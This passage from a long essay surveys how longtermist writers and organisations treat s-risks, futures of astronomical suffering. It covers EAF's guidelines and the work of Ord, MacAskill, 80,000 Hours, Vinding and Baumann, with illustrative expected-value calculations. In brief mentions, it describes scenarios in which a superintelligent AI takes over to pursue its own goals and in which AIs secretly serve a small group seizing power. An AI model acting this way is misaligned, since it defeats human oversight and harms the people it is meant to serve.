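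EAF's public defence was similar. Its managers thought the earlier lack of collaboration between the two camps had limited interest in their research. They expected the guidelines to build trust and bring more outside experts to their workshops. They also felt responsible for ensuring that people who came to care about s-risks through EAF's writing rejected violence.

In a comment on the Effective Altruism Foundation's plans, a reader disputed the terms. The reader argued that longtermists with conventional views already had reason to care about flawed futures and s-risks, so they conceded little by mentioning them, while suffering-focused writers had to present arguments against their own moral views. The reader also asked whether Beckstead's guidelines mentioned negative utilitarianism, prioritarianism or the idea that creating miserable lives is bad while creating happy ones isn't good.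 The guidelines mention none of these. Beckstead does ask longtermists to flag the assumption that it is very valuable for many future generations to exist, a moral assumption that many suffering-focused people reject. But he doesn't ask anyone to set out the arguments against it.

Vollmer replied that both documents recommend mentioning moral uncertainty and arguments that matter to the other side. He thought suffering-focused ethics would persuade more effective altruists if its supporters presented it in a balanced way, and said most feedback on the guidelines had been positive. The reader still saw a difference between the two sets of demands but accepted that the deal might be fair.

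Whether the exchange was fair depends on what people wanted from it. Those who mainly wanted more research on s-risks gave up a controversial argument and gained money, contacts and a hearing. The exchange offered much less to anyone who wanted to convince people that suffering matters more than happiness, because the other side had promised to discuss bad futures but not the moral views that make them seem so important. The reader in the comments suggested two organisations, one for s-risks and one for suffering-focused ethics. People were already discussing a second group, and the Center for Reducing Suffering, which works on both topics, began in 2020.

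The exchange also helped clarify what EAF was asking for. The reader asked whether people could still argue openly against prioritising extinction risks, or in favour of voluntary human extinction. Vollmer said the first seemed fine, but he thought the second "might inspire riskier content", depending on how the author framed it.

### Do the guidelines still apply?

EAF planned to reassess the arrangement at the end of 2020, and Vollmer said it might drop the guidelines if they worked badly. By then the group was called the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). *CLR's Annual Report 2021* (2021) says that staff postponed the review until 2021 and then extended their commitment after talking to Open Philanthropy. So the funder was involved in the decision to continue, as Beckstead had been in the original arrangement.

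CLR still publishes older texts that fit the guidelines badly, including an essay in which Brian Tomasik estimates a 70% chance that settling space would increase suffering. In 2022, Vinding published a long defence of negative utilitarianism against Ord's criticisms outside CLR. So the guidelines didn't remove suffering-focused views from public debate. It is much harder to know whether they discouraged people from writing some essays, because authors rarely announce what they decide not to write.

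The 2021 extension doesn't establish that the guidelines are in force today. EAF, in whose name the managers issued them, ceased operations in 2025.

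## How do leading longtermist books and career guides treat s-risks?

The books and guides that introduce most people to longtermism acknowledge that humanity could survive into a terrible future, but they discuss extinction far more. Toby Ord and William MacAskill, the philosophers who wrote the best-known books, mostly discuss terrible futures as dystopias, or as part of the question of whether the future will be good. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours uses the term "s-risk" and has had a page on the subject since September 2022, but ranks s-risks below its top priorities. These views are not independent, since MacAskill co-founded 80,000 Hours and Ord has been one of its trustees.

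### Ord's dystopias

*The precipice* (Ord, 2020) sorts existential catastrophes by the kind of future humanity gets stuck in: extinction, unrecoverable collapse (people survive without civilisation), or an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value".

An s-risk could fit the last category, but the wording better describes a world without value than one full of suffering. As with Bostrom's definition, a reader could learn all three categories without learning that some outcomes in the third may be much worse than the first.

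Ord also divided dystopias by whether none, some or most of the people living in them want them. In the middle kind, familiar from Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, a minority enforces the dystopia on everyone else. This classification is based on consent rather than suffering. Suppose a galactic civilisation delights its citizens but runs on digital workers who suffer. Whether most of its inhabitants want it depends on whether the workers count as inhabitants and can want anything different.

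Conversely, some dystopias would not be s-risks. The EA Forum's entry on dystopia notes that a permanent world resembling the most prosperous nations could count as a dystopia on some moral theories, because it would fall so far short of what was possible. Bostrom's scenario of an economy run by minds without consciousness would be a catastrophe on many views, but perhaps not on suffering-focused ones, since nobody in it suffers.

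Ord has considered futures in which humanity survives but fares badly. In EA Global's *Fireside Chat with Toby Ord (2018)*, he told MacAskill that even effective altruists often confuse existential risk with extinction risk, and gave a Nazi Reich lasting a million years as an example of the difference. He doubted that the Nazis could have achieved this with the technology of their time, but thought that better surveillance and genetic engineering might make such a regime possible.

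His estimates don't show how likely he thought this was. *The Precipice* puts the total existential risk over the next century at about 1 in 6, and 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks* reprints the table behind that figure. The table lists causes, such as nuclear war (1 in 1,000) and misaligned AI (1 in 10), not outcomes. If only one AI catastrophe in a hundred involved vast suffering, which is a number I have invented for illustration, the chance would be:

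0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000

That would equal Ord's estimate for nuclear war. Even if every number in the table is correct, the numbers don't show whether s-risks deserve as much attention as nuclear weapons.

Tyranny has also been an accessible introduction to the subject for general readers. A 2020 BBC Future article about fates worse than extinction focused on a world dictatorship that nobody could overthrow. In 2024, the YouTube channel Rational Animations made a video about s-risks specifically, which introduced the term to people who might not read a research group's website.

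### Choosing among lasting states

*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) offers a more useful argument for people worried about s-risks, which is that the most important thing about our choices today is how they affect the distant future.

They answer the usual objection, that an action's effects fade over time, with the idea of a "persistent state", a condition the world would probably stay in for an extremely long time once it got there. Suppose the world may soon settle into one of two such states, one better than the other, and we can change the odds. The effects of doing so won't fade, because the state lasts. This is a more exact version of the idea of lock-in.

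Their first pair of persistent states is extinction and survival. To show that survival is better, they assume for the sake of argument that people will on average have lives of "significantly positive welfare". They then compare states that each contain a large population. In one scenario, a superintelligent AI takes over to pursue its own goals. In another, an authoritarian leader uses AI to conquer the world and hands power to an AI successor that shares his ideology. The successor never ages, can copy itself and can watch everyone.

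Either ruler might settle other star systems and employ an enormous workforce, since more resources help with almost any goal. The workers might be AIs, and Greaves and MacAskill say that those AIs' welfare would matter morally.

This is very close to the scenario FRI's researchers had described five years earlier, in which an indifferent AI creates workers that suffer. Greaves and MacAskill don't use the word "s-risk" or the concept in this part of the paper, and they don't say what a poor life for a digital worker might be like.

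Their argument about survivors also rests on a weaker assumption than their argument about extinction. Suppose every future with people in it would be bad, with one scoring −10 and another −100. Making the −10 future more likely and the −100 future less likely would still be worthwhile, even though extinction, at zero, would be better than both. A person who gives suffering great weight can therefore reject the case for preventing extinction and still accept the case for improving futures in which people survive.

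The paper compares the value of different ways to spend $100, using three estimates of how many beings the future will contain. For comparison, $100 spent on malaria bednets saves about 0.025 lives in the near future.

| Use of $100 | 10²⁴ future beings | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ | Does it assume that future lives are good on average? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 lives | 0.3 | 0.00003 | Yes |
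| Preventing extinction by pandemic | 200 million lives | 200 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Making superintelligent AI safer | Equivalent to a trillion lives | A million | 100 | Only for the part that prevents extinction |

For the AI row, Greaves and MacAskill cautiously assume that the chance this century of an AI catastrophe "as bad as or worse than human extinction" is at least 0.1%, and that $1 billion would avert 1% of such catastrophes. They use one figure for all these catastrophes, whether everyone dies or everyone lives in misery.

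The figure hides a lot if the outcomes differ in badness. Let a good future score 100 and extinction 0, and suppose that one AI catastrophe in ten leads to a hell as bad as the good future is good. The average catastrophe then costs:

(0.9 × 100) + (0.1 × 200) = 110

That is only 10% worse than if every catastrophe were extinction, so someone who weights happiness and suffering equally can safely ignore the difference. For someone who gives suffering a hundred times as much weight, hell scores −10,000 and the average loss is:

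(0.9 × 100) + (0.1 × 10,100) = 1,100

About 92% of that loss comes from the one catastrophe in ten that leads to hell. She has even more reason than Greaves and MacAskill to spend money on AI safety, but she should care a great deal about which failures the money prevents, and she can't learn that from a single figure.

### MacAskill's case for optimism

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), a book for general readers, MacAskill spent a chapter on whether the future will be good or bad. He began with people alive today, citing studies that asked people how satisfied they were with their lives, or interrupted them during the day to ask how they felt or whether they would skip what they were doing. He concluded that most people probably have lives with more good than bad, though a substantial minority don't.

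He next looked at the trend. People in richer countries tend to say they are happier, so he thought economic growth had probably improved human lives and could go on improving them. This is reasonable evidence about people much like us, but weak evidence about minds designed for a purpose, which may not own wealth and whose happiness may not depend on it.

The optimistic trend holds for humans, but economic growth has also meant more farmed animals living in worse conditions. MacAskill thought that chickens and pigs on factory farms have lives so bad that it would be better if they had never lived, and he was unsure about wild animals, which are far more numerous.

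MacAskill relied most on the argument that people often create things because they are good, but rarely because they are bad. Sadists exist, and some have ruled countries, but far more people would work to build the best possible world than the worst one. He therefore thought the best futures much more likely than the worst. He allowed that the worst futures might be more bad than the best are good, but judged that the difference in likelihood mattered more, so that the future is good on average.

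This argument is convincing as a comparison of the two extremes. But in most s-risk scenarios, as in factory farming, the suffering is a side effect, so the rarity of sadists doesn't make it less likely.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a wonderful future that scores +100, a 0.1% chance of a deliberate hell that scores −100, and a 50% chance of a careless future that scores −5. All other futures score zero. With equal weights, the average is:

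(0.1 × 100) − (0.001 × 100) − (0.5 × 5) = 7.4

MacAskill's optimism survives, because the good futures are so much better than the careless ones are bad. Now give suffering ten times as much weight:

10 − 1 − 25 = −16

The average is now negative, and nearly all the harm comes from carelessness. A pessimist can therefore agree with MacAskill that hardly anyone wants hell. The rarity of sadists would matter much more if deliberate hells were thousands of times worse than careless ones, as Christiano had suggested.

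Philosophers with suffering-focused views can also accept all of MacAskill's forecasts but object to his letting happy lives make up for miserable ones when he adds up the future's value. He argued in another chapter that creating happy people is good, which they dispute.

### The case laid out on both sides

The same year, a contributor to the EA Forum complained, in an entry to a contest that rewarded criticism of effective altruism, that effective altruists prioritised survival without checking systematically whether the future would be worth having. Most of the longtermists he had spoken to said they were considering that question explicitly for the first time. So he listed the arguments on each side, with supporting points and replies.

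| | Reasons to expect a good future | Reasons to expect a bad one |
|---|---|---|
| **History** | Violence, disease and poverty have declined | People have a terrible record of harming each other and animals |
| **Intentions** | Technology gives people more of what they want, and they tend to want good things | People also want power, status and revenge, and may use other minds as labourers or test subjects |
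| **Evolution** | It sometimes favours altruism | It tends to produce more suffering than happiness, as in wild animals |
| **Self-protection** | Beings that can suffer may also be able to defend their interests | They may be small, strange minds under someone else's control |
| **Bargaining** | Agents gain by cooperating | Agents gain by threatening to create suffering |
| **Other** | Our descendants may discover moral truths and act on them | Great wealth may not make people happier |

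Some of the entries are weaker than others. If wealth fails to make people happier, that is a reason to expect less improvement, but not to expect lives worse than nonexistence, as the critic himself noted. A discovery about morality would help only if our descendants cared about it.

The row on self-protection is the most important one for s-risks. Many oppressed groups of people have gained rights by striking, fighting or voting, which farmed animals have never been able to do. The history of human progress is a good guide to the prospects of future minds if most of them resemble workers who can quit, but not if they resemble chickens.

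The critic scored each argument by how strongly it counted and tried several ways of combining the scores, both his own and other people's. The total was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40% of the time, weakly positive 30% of the time, and almost never highly positive. These percentages describe how often the spreadsheet produced each result, not how likely the future is to be bad. The results also depend on how a person splits overlapping arguments. Factory farming, for example, could count under history, intentions and self-protection.

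His recommendation didn't depend on the exact total. He argued that if survival is less valuable than longtermists had assumed, they should move some money and effort from "population risks", which affect how many beings will exist, to "quality risks", which affect how well those beings live. Quality risks include s-risks, but also the risk of a pleasant civilisation that could have been much better. His suggestions included some kinds of AI safety research, work on cooperation and digital minds, and persuading people to care about a wider range of beings.

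### What 80,000 Hours recommends

Unlike a book author, a careers adviser has to tell people whether to work on a danger, as well as whether it matters. 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice, has ranked s-risks several times.

| Date | Where 80,000 Hours put s-risks | How it described them |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | One of 17 "potential highest priorities" | A risk of an outcome "much worse than extinction" |
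| 2022 | "Potential highest priority", then a profile marked "sometimes recommended" | A risk of vastly more suffering than has existed on Earth so far |
| June 2025 | "Emerging priorities" | More speculative for now, but could become critical as AI develops |
| Autumn 2026 | Still among six "emerging priorities" | |

For the first list, 80,000 Hours combined its own ideas with suggestions from six advisers. It said the problems might be as pressing as its top priorities, but that it hadn't investigated them enough to know. It gave s-risks two sentences and a link, and presented research on them as a branch of "global priorities research", the study of which problems matter most.

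Two longer entries on the same list drew on work by s-risk researchers, though neither mentioned s-risks. One, on leaders with sadistic or psychopathic traits, summarised a post by David Althaus and Tobias Baumann. The other, on governing outer space, cited a post by Baumann for the argument and for next steps. By 2020, some of these researchers' ideas were already reaching career-changers through such citations, without the s-risk label.

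In 2022 the EA Forum's encyclopedia recorded that 80,000 Hours rated s-risks a "potential highest priority area". Benjamin Hilton's profile for 80,000 Hours, dated 16 September 2022, gives the fullest account of the organisation's reasons. 80,000 Hours described the depth of its research as "exploratory". It said s-risk work could be among the best ways to improve the long-term future, but that it knew of fewer high-impact opportunities there than in its top problem areas.

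The profile's main reason for thinking s-risks may be unlikely is similar to MacAskill's. Agents generally pursue happiness and avoid suffering, so there may be strong incentives to prevent the worst outcomes. Against this, the profile said that technological progress will probably take humanity into space, that more advanced technology will give anyone who wants to cause suffering more ways to do it, and that slavery and factory farming are precedents. A footnote added that a flourishing future may need many things to go right, while extreme suffering is bad on almost any view.

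80,000 Hours saw two main ways to reduce s-risks. "Narrow" work tries to make particular technologies safer, and "broad" work, such as promoting international cooperation, removes incentives for war, hostage-taking and torture. It warned that only some of the AI work it recommends is directly relevant, including research on how AI systems interact and on preventing design mistakes from having extremely bad results. Because so much was uncertain, it thought people should understand the area well before trying to achieve anything substantial.

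This is sensible advice, but it makes the field hard to enter. Someone who wants to reduce s-risks has to study for a long time first and may then find no suitable job, whereas a new pandemic researcher can join an established laboratory. Good opportunities are scarce partly because the field is small, so it would be a mistake to treat the scarcity as evidence that the problem matters less.

80,000 Hours gives a slightly different reason in its general article on existential risk. It discusses s-risks near the end, in its replies to people who might not want to prioritise safeguarding civilisation. 80,000 Hours grants that preventing an s-risk "could be even more important" than preventing extinction if there is something we can do today, but says that most proposals of this kind are not yet as well worked out. The passage doesn't mention the low probability of s-risks.

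The next change came after 80,000 Hours decided in April 2025 to focus on helping people make the arrival of human-level AI go well. *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025) listed s-risks with the moral status of digital minds and "gradual disempowerment" (people slowly losing control to AI) as problems that were "currently more speculative". The organisation kept s-risks on the list even though it removed global priorities research, the heading under which it had once filed them, along with other work that it considered a method rather than a problem.

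80,000 Hours gave much more prominence to one kind of fate worse than extinction. It replaced its entry on stable totalitarianism with a new profile on "AI-enabled power grabs", which it put near the top of its list. A small group might use AI to take over a country or the world, perhaps by building AIs that secretly serve them. 80,000 Hours thought it could be more important for additional people to work on this than on the danger of AI itself taking over, partly because so few people were working on power grabs. A permanent tyranny could also lead to astronomical suffering, but in its announcement 80,000 Hours justified the change by citing the concentration of power and didn't credit s-risk researchers.

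In autumn 2026 the 80,000 Hours website still listed s-risks in its menu. The number of articles and podcasts that 80,000 Hours has tagged with each problem gives a rough idea of how much it discusses that problem.

| Problem | Tagged items |
|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics | 46 |
| Nuclear war | 36 |
| Power-seeking AI systems | 29 |
| Moral status of digital minds | 18 |
| AI-enabled power grabs | 17 |
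| Wild animal suffering | 14 |
| **S-risks** | **11** |
| Space governance | 8 |

Nine of the 11 items with the tag are podcast episodes, and only one is a profile. The tag is applied fairly loosely, since it includes a 2018 episode about feeding the world through a nuclear winter. Three of the episodes date from 2026, more than from any earlier year, so the site still covers the subject.

80,000 Hours' current career guide explains the ranking to newcomers in *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, which defines an existential risk as one that threatens a permanent loss of civilisation's potential, "whether via extinction or lock-in of a worse future". To show why this matters, the guide compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, after which civilisation recovers, with one that kills everyone. The second is much worse only if the recovered civilisation goes on to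 have a good future. The guide says there is a good chance that surviving societies will eventually solve problems like poverty and disease, but that doesn't settle how they will treat other kinds of mind.

### Better futures for survivors

MacAskill returned to the quality of the future in "Better Futures", a series of essays that he began publishing in 2025 with Forethought, a research group he helped to set up in Oxford. He separated the chance that humanity survives from the value of the future if it does. In his illustration, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and a surviving future achieves on average only 10% of what the best feasible future would. Out of a possible 100, the future is then worth:

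0.8 × 10 = 8

Making survival certain would raise the future's expected value from 8 to 10, a gain of 2. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80, a gain of 72. On these numbers, falling short is 36 times as large a problem as dying out. This comparison of scale doesn't show that improving the future is as easy as preventing a pandemic.

This is a big change of emphasis for longtermism, and it supports one claim s-risk researchers had made since 2016, that survival isn't enough. But MacAskill was mainly concerned with futures that are decent when they could have been magnificent. He applied the reasoning about the future's quality more to missed happiness than to extreme suffering.

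Which of those should come first depends on the same moral weights as before. Suppose that of 100 surviving futures, 99 score 10 and one is a hell that scores −100. The average is 8.9. Turning the hell into an ordinary future would raise the average by 1.1, while lifting the ordinary futures from 10 to 12 would raise it by nearly 2. A person with equal weights might therefore reasonably work on the ordinary futures. If suffering counts a hundred times as much, the hell scores −10,000 and the average falls to about −90. Preventing the hell is then worth about 50 times as much as improving all the others. Because the average is negative, raising the chance of survival, one half of MacAskill's formula, would also make the expected outcome worse.

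In March 2025, a few months before the essays appeared, the EA Forum held an "Existential Choices Debate Week". Readers voted on whether extra effort would do more good by reducing the chance of extinction or by increasing the value of futures in which humanity survives. This gave the quality of the future the same prominence as survival, which longtermists had seldom done in their introductory texts. But the vote couldn't measure support for reducing s-risks. Someone who wants to turn a comfortable civilisation into a utopia and someone who wants to prevent the torture of digital minds would both vote for increasing the value of futures, though they might fund completely different projects.

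## What do the books devoted to worst-case futures argue?

Ord and MacAskill treated terrible futures as one part of a larger subject. Tobias Baumann and Magnus Vinding, who founded the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) in 2020, wrote whole books about preventing suffering. Vinding argued that preventing the most extreme suffering should take priority over everything else, and Baumann wrote a short introduction to s-risks. Both focused much of their advice on people's values and political institutions, partly because nobody can predict which disaster will happen.

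### Vinding's case for putting extreme suffering first

In *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020), Vinding defends the moderate claim that reducing suffering deserves special priority in practice, which people can believe for many different reasons. He also defends the much stronger claim that preventing the most extreme suffering matters more than anything else. Vinding used to be a classical utilitarian. He says he dismissed such arguments mainly because he avoided thinking about how bad suffering can get.

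Vinding asks readers how long they would endure the worst possible suffering in return for ten years of the greatest possible happiness. Many would refuse. He thinks even the most willing would accept only about a day, which is 3,650 days of bliss for one of agony, and that hardly anyone would accept ten years of each. This guess is plausible, but it supports only the moderate claim and not the stronger one, because 3,650 to one is still a finite exchange rate. Someone who accepted that rate but expected the future to contain a million units of happiness for each unit of suffering would want humanity to survive.

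Trades between people are harder to defend. Suppose that torturing one person on television would delight billions of viewers. Most of us think this would be wrong however large the audience, but we may be reacting to the cruelty or the lack of consent. So Vinding compares it with a case where torturing one person is the only way to save a crowd from worse torture. He thinks this is still horrible, but much easier to justify. Since the victim doesn't consent in either case, the comparison suggests that preventing suffering can justify things that creating pleasure can't.

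Vinding also cites the philosopher Derek Parfit's "compensation principle", according to which benefits to a person who is already well off can't make up for another person's burdens. Parfit called it clearly true. But Vinding admits in a footnote that Parfit elsewhere thought the good lives of some people could compensate for the bad lives of others.

The stronger claim depends on what Vinding calls the "principle of sympathy for intense suffering". The principle gives the highest priority to preventing moments of suffering that the sufferers can't consent to, even if they try their hardest, and that they judge nothing good could make up for.

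One of his examples is Dax Cowart, a pilot who suffered severe burns in a 1973 gas explosion. Doctors treated him for 14 months, although he kept asking to die. He later earned a law degree, married and described his life as happy, but he still wished the doctors had let him die and thought no happiness could compensate for what he had been through.

Somebody in ecstasy might make the opposite judgement, that the feeling is worth any amount of agony. Vinding doubts that such states exist, but says that if they do, we should resolve the conflict by siding with the person who is worst off. A critic could reply that people in agony are no better at judging the value of a happy life than happy people are at judging agony. Cowart's case is a partial answer, since he held to his judgement long after the worst was over. But the principle applies even if someone only briefly finds the pain unbearable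 and beyond compensation, so it would have applied to Cowart even if he had later thanked his doctors.

Another objection is that evolution has distorted our intuitions. As the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics* explains it, a deadly injury typically reduces an animal's reproductive success more than an event such as mating increases it, so evolved creatures may overrate suffering compared with happiness. This could explain why agony feels so terrible, but it is no less terrible for those who feel it. The objection matters more for forecasts. Carl Shulman pointed out that the designer of a digital mind needn't copy the limits evolution has put on pleasure, so a ratio of suffering to pleasure taken from human experience may not apply to such minds.

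An EA Forum reader's *Short Review on Part I* praised the length of Vinding's list of arguments and noted that he appeals to intuition instead of giving a specific definition of suffering. The book does define it, as an overall bad feeling, but Vinding says nobody can be more precise than that. He excludes experiences that are partly unpleasant but good overall, such as a bittersweet sorrow. Animals can't tell us whether they find their pain unbearable, so he suggests comparing its intensity with that of pain people can't bear, though he admits that outside observers can only guess. Guessing would be harder with digital minds, which might be the victims of many s-risks.

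### The objections he answers

Vinding concedes that his stronger claim has the uncomfortable implication that it would in theory be right to push a button that painlessly ended all sentient life, if the only alternative were to let life go on with all its extreme suffering. A button that removed only the extreme suffering could be better still. He asks people who find the implication absurd whether they would push a button to create a world containing such suffering.

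Vinding thinks that in practice, trying to end all life would be a serious mistake, even for someone who cares only about suffering. The attempt would probably fail and leave a less stable and less compassionate world, and a crueller civilisation might settle our part of the universe. Many philosophers with suffering-focused views also think that killing is wrong in itself. Vinding quotes Daniel Breyer, a scholar of Buddhism, who compares a Buddhist who wants to end suffering to a doctor who wants to eliminate cancer but hasn't succeeded if she kills the patient.

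Another objection compares suffering to potato chips. Suffering seems overwhelmingly important to people in pain, but people eating chips also stop caring about their health, and nobody concludes that chips are overwhelmingly important. Vinding answers that cravings look foolish on calm reflection, whereas many people still care about preventing suffering when they feel fine. He cites a Future of Life Institute survey in which over 14,000 people chose an ideal goal for a future civilisation. "Minimizing suffering" was the most popular answer by a large margin.

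The answer about cravings is good, but the survey is weaker evidence. People who respond to a survey about the future of civilisation may not be typical. A respondent could also choose that answer because she thinks suffering is the bigger practical problem, while giving it the same moral weight as happiness. Vinding acknowledges the second possibility but thinks the responses partly reflect a belief that suffering matters more.

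Vinding develops these arguments further in *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023), which includes several essays on whether some suffering is so bad that no amount of milder discomfort could equal it, and a part that replies to critics. Those essays are mainly about moral theory, so they strengthen the ethical part of the case for reducing s-risks more than its forecasts.

### From ethics to outer space

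Vinding's "astronomical atrocity problem" asks whether 10³² happy people could justify the existence of 10²⁴ others whose lives are full of extreme suffering. In this future, 99.999999% of people are happy, but the number who suffer is over a hundred trillion times Earth's current population. For someone with a finite exchange rate between happiness and suffering, the answer depends on whether a hundred million happy people are enough to make up for one miserable person. By Vinding's principle, no number of happy people would be enough.

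He argues that such outcomes require only two things: large-scale settlement of space, and settlers who don't care enough about suffering. Companies already plan to colonise Mars, and people already run factory farms, so he thinks we can't dismiss the combination as extremely unlikely. But these two conditions aren't enough, because careless settlers who relied on robots that couldn't feel anything and took no animals with them wouldn't cause astronomical suffering.

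Vinding also draws on the political scientist Daniel Deudney and the author Phil Torres, who expect space settlement to lead to constant insecurity and war. If they are right, people who care mainly about survival also have a reason to oppose settlement. But Vinding warns against opposing it in every case, because if it is going to happen anyway, discouraging the most compassionate settlers would leave space to less compassionate people.

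Vinding takes the same long-term view of David Pearce's proposal to abolish suffering through biotechnology. It may be possible, judging by people with rare genetic conditions such as Jo Cameron, a retired Scottish teacher who feels almost no pain or anxiety and is reportedly very kind. But Vinding doesn't think altruists should focus on making humans unable to suffer in the short term. He notes that Pearce considers people's values, not technology, the main obstacle to the project. He adds that people who have suffered tend to be more sympathetic to others, so it could be dangerous to remove suffering from the only species able to help all other species.

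He also warns about "proportion bias", the tendency to care more about helping 100 people out of 100 than 100 out of 1,000. Freeing all of Earth from suffering sounds like a greater achievement than preventing a fraction of the suffering in a galaxy, even if the second would spare far more victims.

Vinding is less persuasive when he applies this arithmetic to donations. In a future with 10²⁴ people in agony, a donor who prevented one part in 10²⁴ of the suffering would spare one person a lifetime of it. He says it isn't far-fetched that $100 could achieve this. But preventing even a small fraction of the suffering isn't necessarily easy, and a donation with such remote effects could also make things slightly worse.

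### Why a second organisation?

The Foundational Research Institute became the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in 2020, leaving "suffering" out of its new name, while Baumann and Vinding included the word in the name of their own group. The two groups were on good terms. CLR's parent organisation partly funded *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, in which Vinding described both groups as possible places to donate and disclosed that he had co-founded one of them.

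CLR and Vinding differed mainly over strategy. CLR had come to focus on conflict between advanced AI systems. Vinding argued that making people care more about suffering was better than trying to steer particular technologies. He pointed out that nobody knows in much detail what the important technologies will be, so research on the wrong ones could be wasted. Factory farming, for example, needed big farms, trucks and slaughterhouses, and a campaign against any one of these would probably have achieved less than persuading people to take animals' suffering seriously. He thought that even if a single technology turns out to be decisive, its developers will understand it much better than outside altruists, so the best approach is to make the developers care about suffering.

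Technical problems matter more than that last argument implies. Compassionate developers might build a compassionate AI, which a rival could extort by threatening simulated people. The developers would need more than compassion to prevent this. Surrogate goals might help, and Baumann himself had worked on those before CRS existed.

The disagreement also depends on how AI develops. On Docker's podcast *Magnus Vinding on reducing suffering* (2021), Vinding discussed why he expected AI progress to be gradual and spread across many systems, which would leave time for changes in public values to have an effect. If a few companies build systems that lock in the world's direction within several years, influencing those companies and their systems directly looks much more urgent.

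Vinding also disagreed with CLR's parent organisation about how openly to argue. A year before the book came out, the organisation had asked suffering-focused writers to promote pessimism about the future less. Vinding shared its aim of cooperating with people who had other values, but he didn't think this required silence. He argued that John Stuart Mill's defence of free discussion applies to people who keep their own opinions quiet for the sake of cooperation as well as to censors. In his view, public argument about values helps everyone reach better ones, as it did with slavery.

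### Baumann's introduction to s-risks

Baumann independently published *Avoiding the Worst*, a book of about 100 pages, in 2022. The Center for Reducing Suffering, which distributes it, calls it the first comprehensive introduction to the subject. Its three parts cover what s-risks are, whether to prioritise them and how to reduce them. *Review of the book* (Rozas, 2023), written for the academic journal *Eidos*, summarises the argument in detail and criticises some of it.

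Baumann sorts s-risks by their cause.

| Type | What causes the suffering | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agential | Somebody intends it | A sadistic dictator tortures enormous numbers of people |
| Incidental | It is a side effect of something useful to others | A laboratory experiments on vast numbers of artificial minds because this is cheap |
| Natural | Nobody is responsible | Wild animals starve or fall to predators on many planets |

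He also advises readers to ignore s-risks that we can't influence, such as suffering in unreachable parts of the universe. Some s-risks are still unknown. The ancient Greeks couldn't have worried about nuclear war, and we may be equally unable to imagine the worst dangers of the distant future.

Baumann begins his case for prioritizing s-risks by assuming that suffering matters equally whenever it happens and that most individuals who will ever live are yet to be born. He puts the probability of an s-risk at no less than one in a thousand. This is the same as Ord's estimate of the existential risk from nuclear war over the next century, though Baumann's figure isn't limited to one century. Since the number of victims could be astronomical, even a one-in-a-thousand chance gives a very large expected amount of suffering.

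Rozas objects that multiplying probabilities by stakes can lead to "fanaticism", in which an outcome dominates our decisions however unlikely it is. One in a thousand is not a tiny probability, so Baumann's basic argument doesn't seem fanatical. The trouble begins when we use the same method to compare s-risks with each other:

- a one-in-a-thousand chance of 10²⁰ victims gives 10¹⁷ expected victims
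- a one-in-a-trillion chance of 10³⁵ victims gives 10²³

The second danger will almost certainly never happen, but by this method it deserves a million times as much concern as the first. Rozas admits that philosophers have no good alternative to expected value yet. He suggests that people who reject fanaticism could work on the more probable s-risks, even if those are less severe.

He also objects to Baumann's definition, which refers to an unprecedented, astronomical total of suffering. His counterexample is a universe of wonderful lives that each include a few minutes of mild discomfort. It is essentially the same as the example of a utopia with headaches, which had already led CLR to change its own definition.

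Rozas considers measuring average well-being instead, or counting lives that contain more bad than good, but accepts that these have unpleasant implications too. If everyone is in agony, adding people whose agony is slightly milder raises the average. Counting only bad lives ignores someone who is tortured for a week in an otherwise happy life. He prefers to call any possible future with a substantial amount of suffering an s-risk. That would let him describe the rise of factory farming as an s-risk that has already happened, but it would make the term much less distinctive.

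### From scenarios to risk factors

If we can't foresee most s-risks, a list of scenarios will miss many of them. Baumann therefore looks for risk factors, conditions that make many different disasters more likely.

Althaus and Baumann (2020) observed in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* that dictators with narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits had been involved in some of history's greatest catastrophes. Such a leader might torture people for pleasure, start a war, make cruel threats or neglect the welfare of digital workers. Keeping such people out of power would reduce all of these risks, so someone who wants to prevent them doesn't need to know which is most likely.

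Suppose there are ten possible s-risks. Each has a 0.1% chance of happening under ordinary leaders and a 1% chance if a malevolent leader takes power, which has a 20% chance of happening. The probability of each s-risk is then:

(0.8 × 0.1%) + (0.2 × 1%) = 0.28%

The ten probabilities add up to 2.8%. Preventing one of the ten scenarios would remove 0.28 percentage points from the total. Halving the chance of a malevolent leader would lower each probability to 0.19% and remove 0.9 points, over three times as much. It would also reduce the risk of scenarios nobody had thought of, as long as malevolent leaders made those more likely too.

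I invented these numbers, and they don't account for how hard each goal would be to achieve. Halving the chance that a sadist gains power could be far harder than preventing one well-understood disaster. Broad risk factors are also less likely to be neglected, since people have many other reasons to want decent leaders. Althaus and Baumann presented this broad appeal as an advantage, because work on malevolence would be valuable from many moral perspectives. It makes allies easier to find, but a donor who wants to fund what others overlook may need a narrower project.

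Most of Baumann's practical advice fits this approach. According to Rozas, he recommends building a movement that can act when more is known, improving political institutions and extending moral concern to all sentient beings. He thinks nobody can realistically halt technological progress, so people should try to ensure that ethics and AI safety keep up with it, without causing the kind of instability that leads to arms races or gives malevolent people access to dangerous technology.

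Baumann pays particular attention to moral advocacy but warns that it could backfire by provoking conflict or spreading the wrong values. Rozas thinks backfiring is much less likely than a good result. He is probably right about most campaigns, but Baumann's warning is plausible. For example, someone who learns to value wild animals as part of nature might want to spread them to other planets.

Baumann also acknowledges that the effects of our actions are hard to predict and that later generations may undo them, but he replies that early work in such a neglected field is likely to be especially valuable. Vinding has since suggested another answer in *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*, arguing that people can try to have the right attitudes towards suffering even if they can't work out which actions have the best consequences. This helps them live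 with the uncertainty, but it is less useful to a foundation deciding which of two projects to fund.

### Taking the concern into politics

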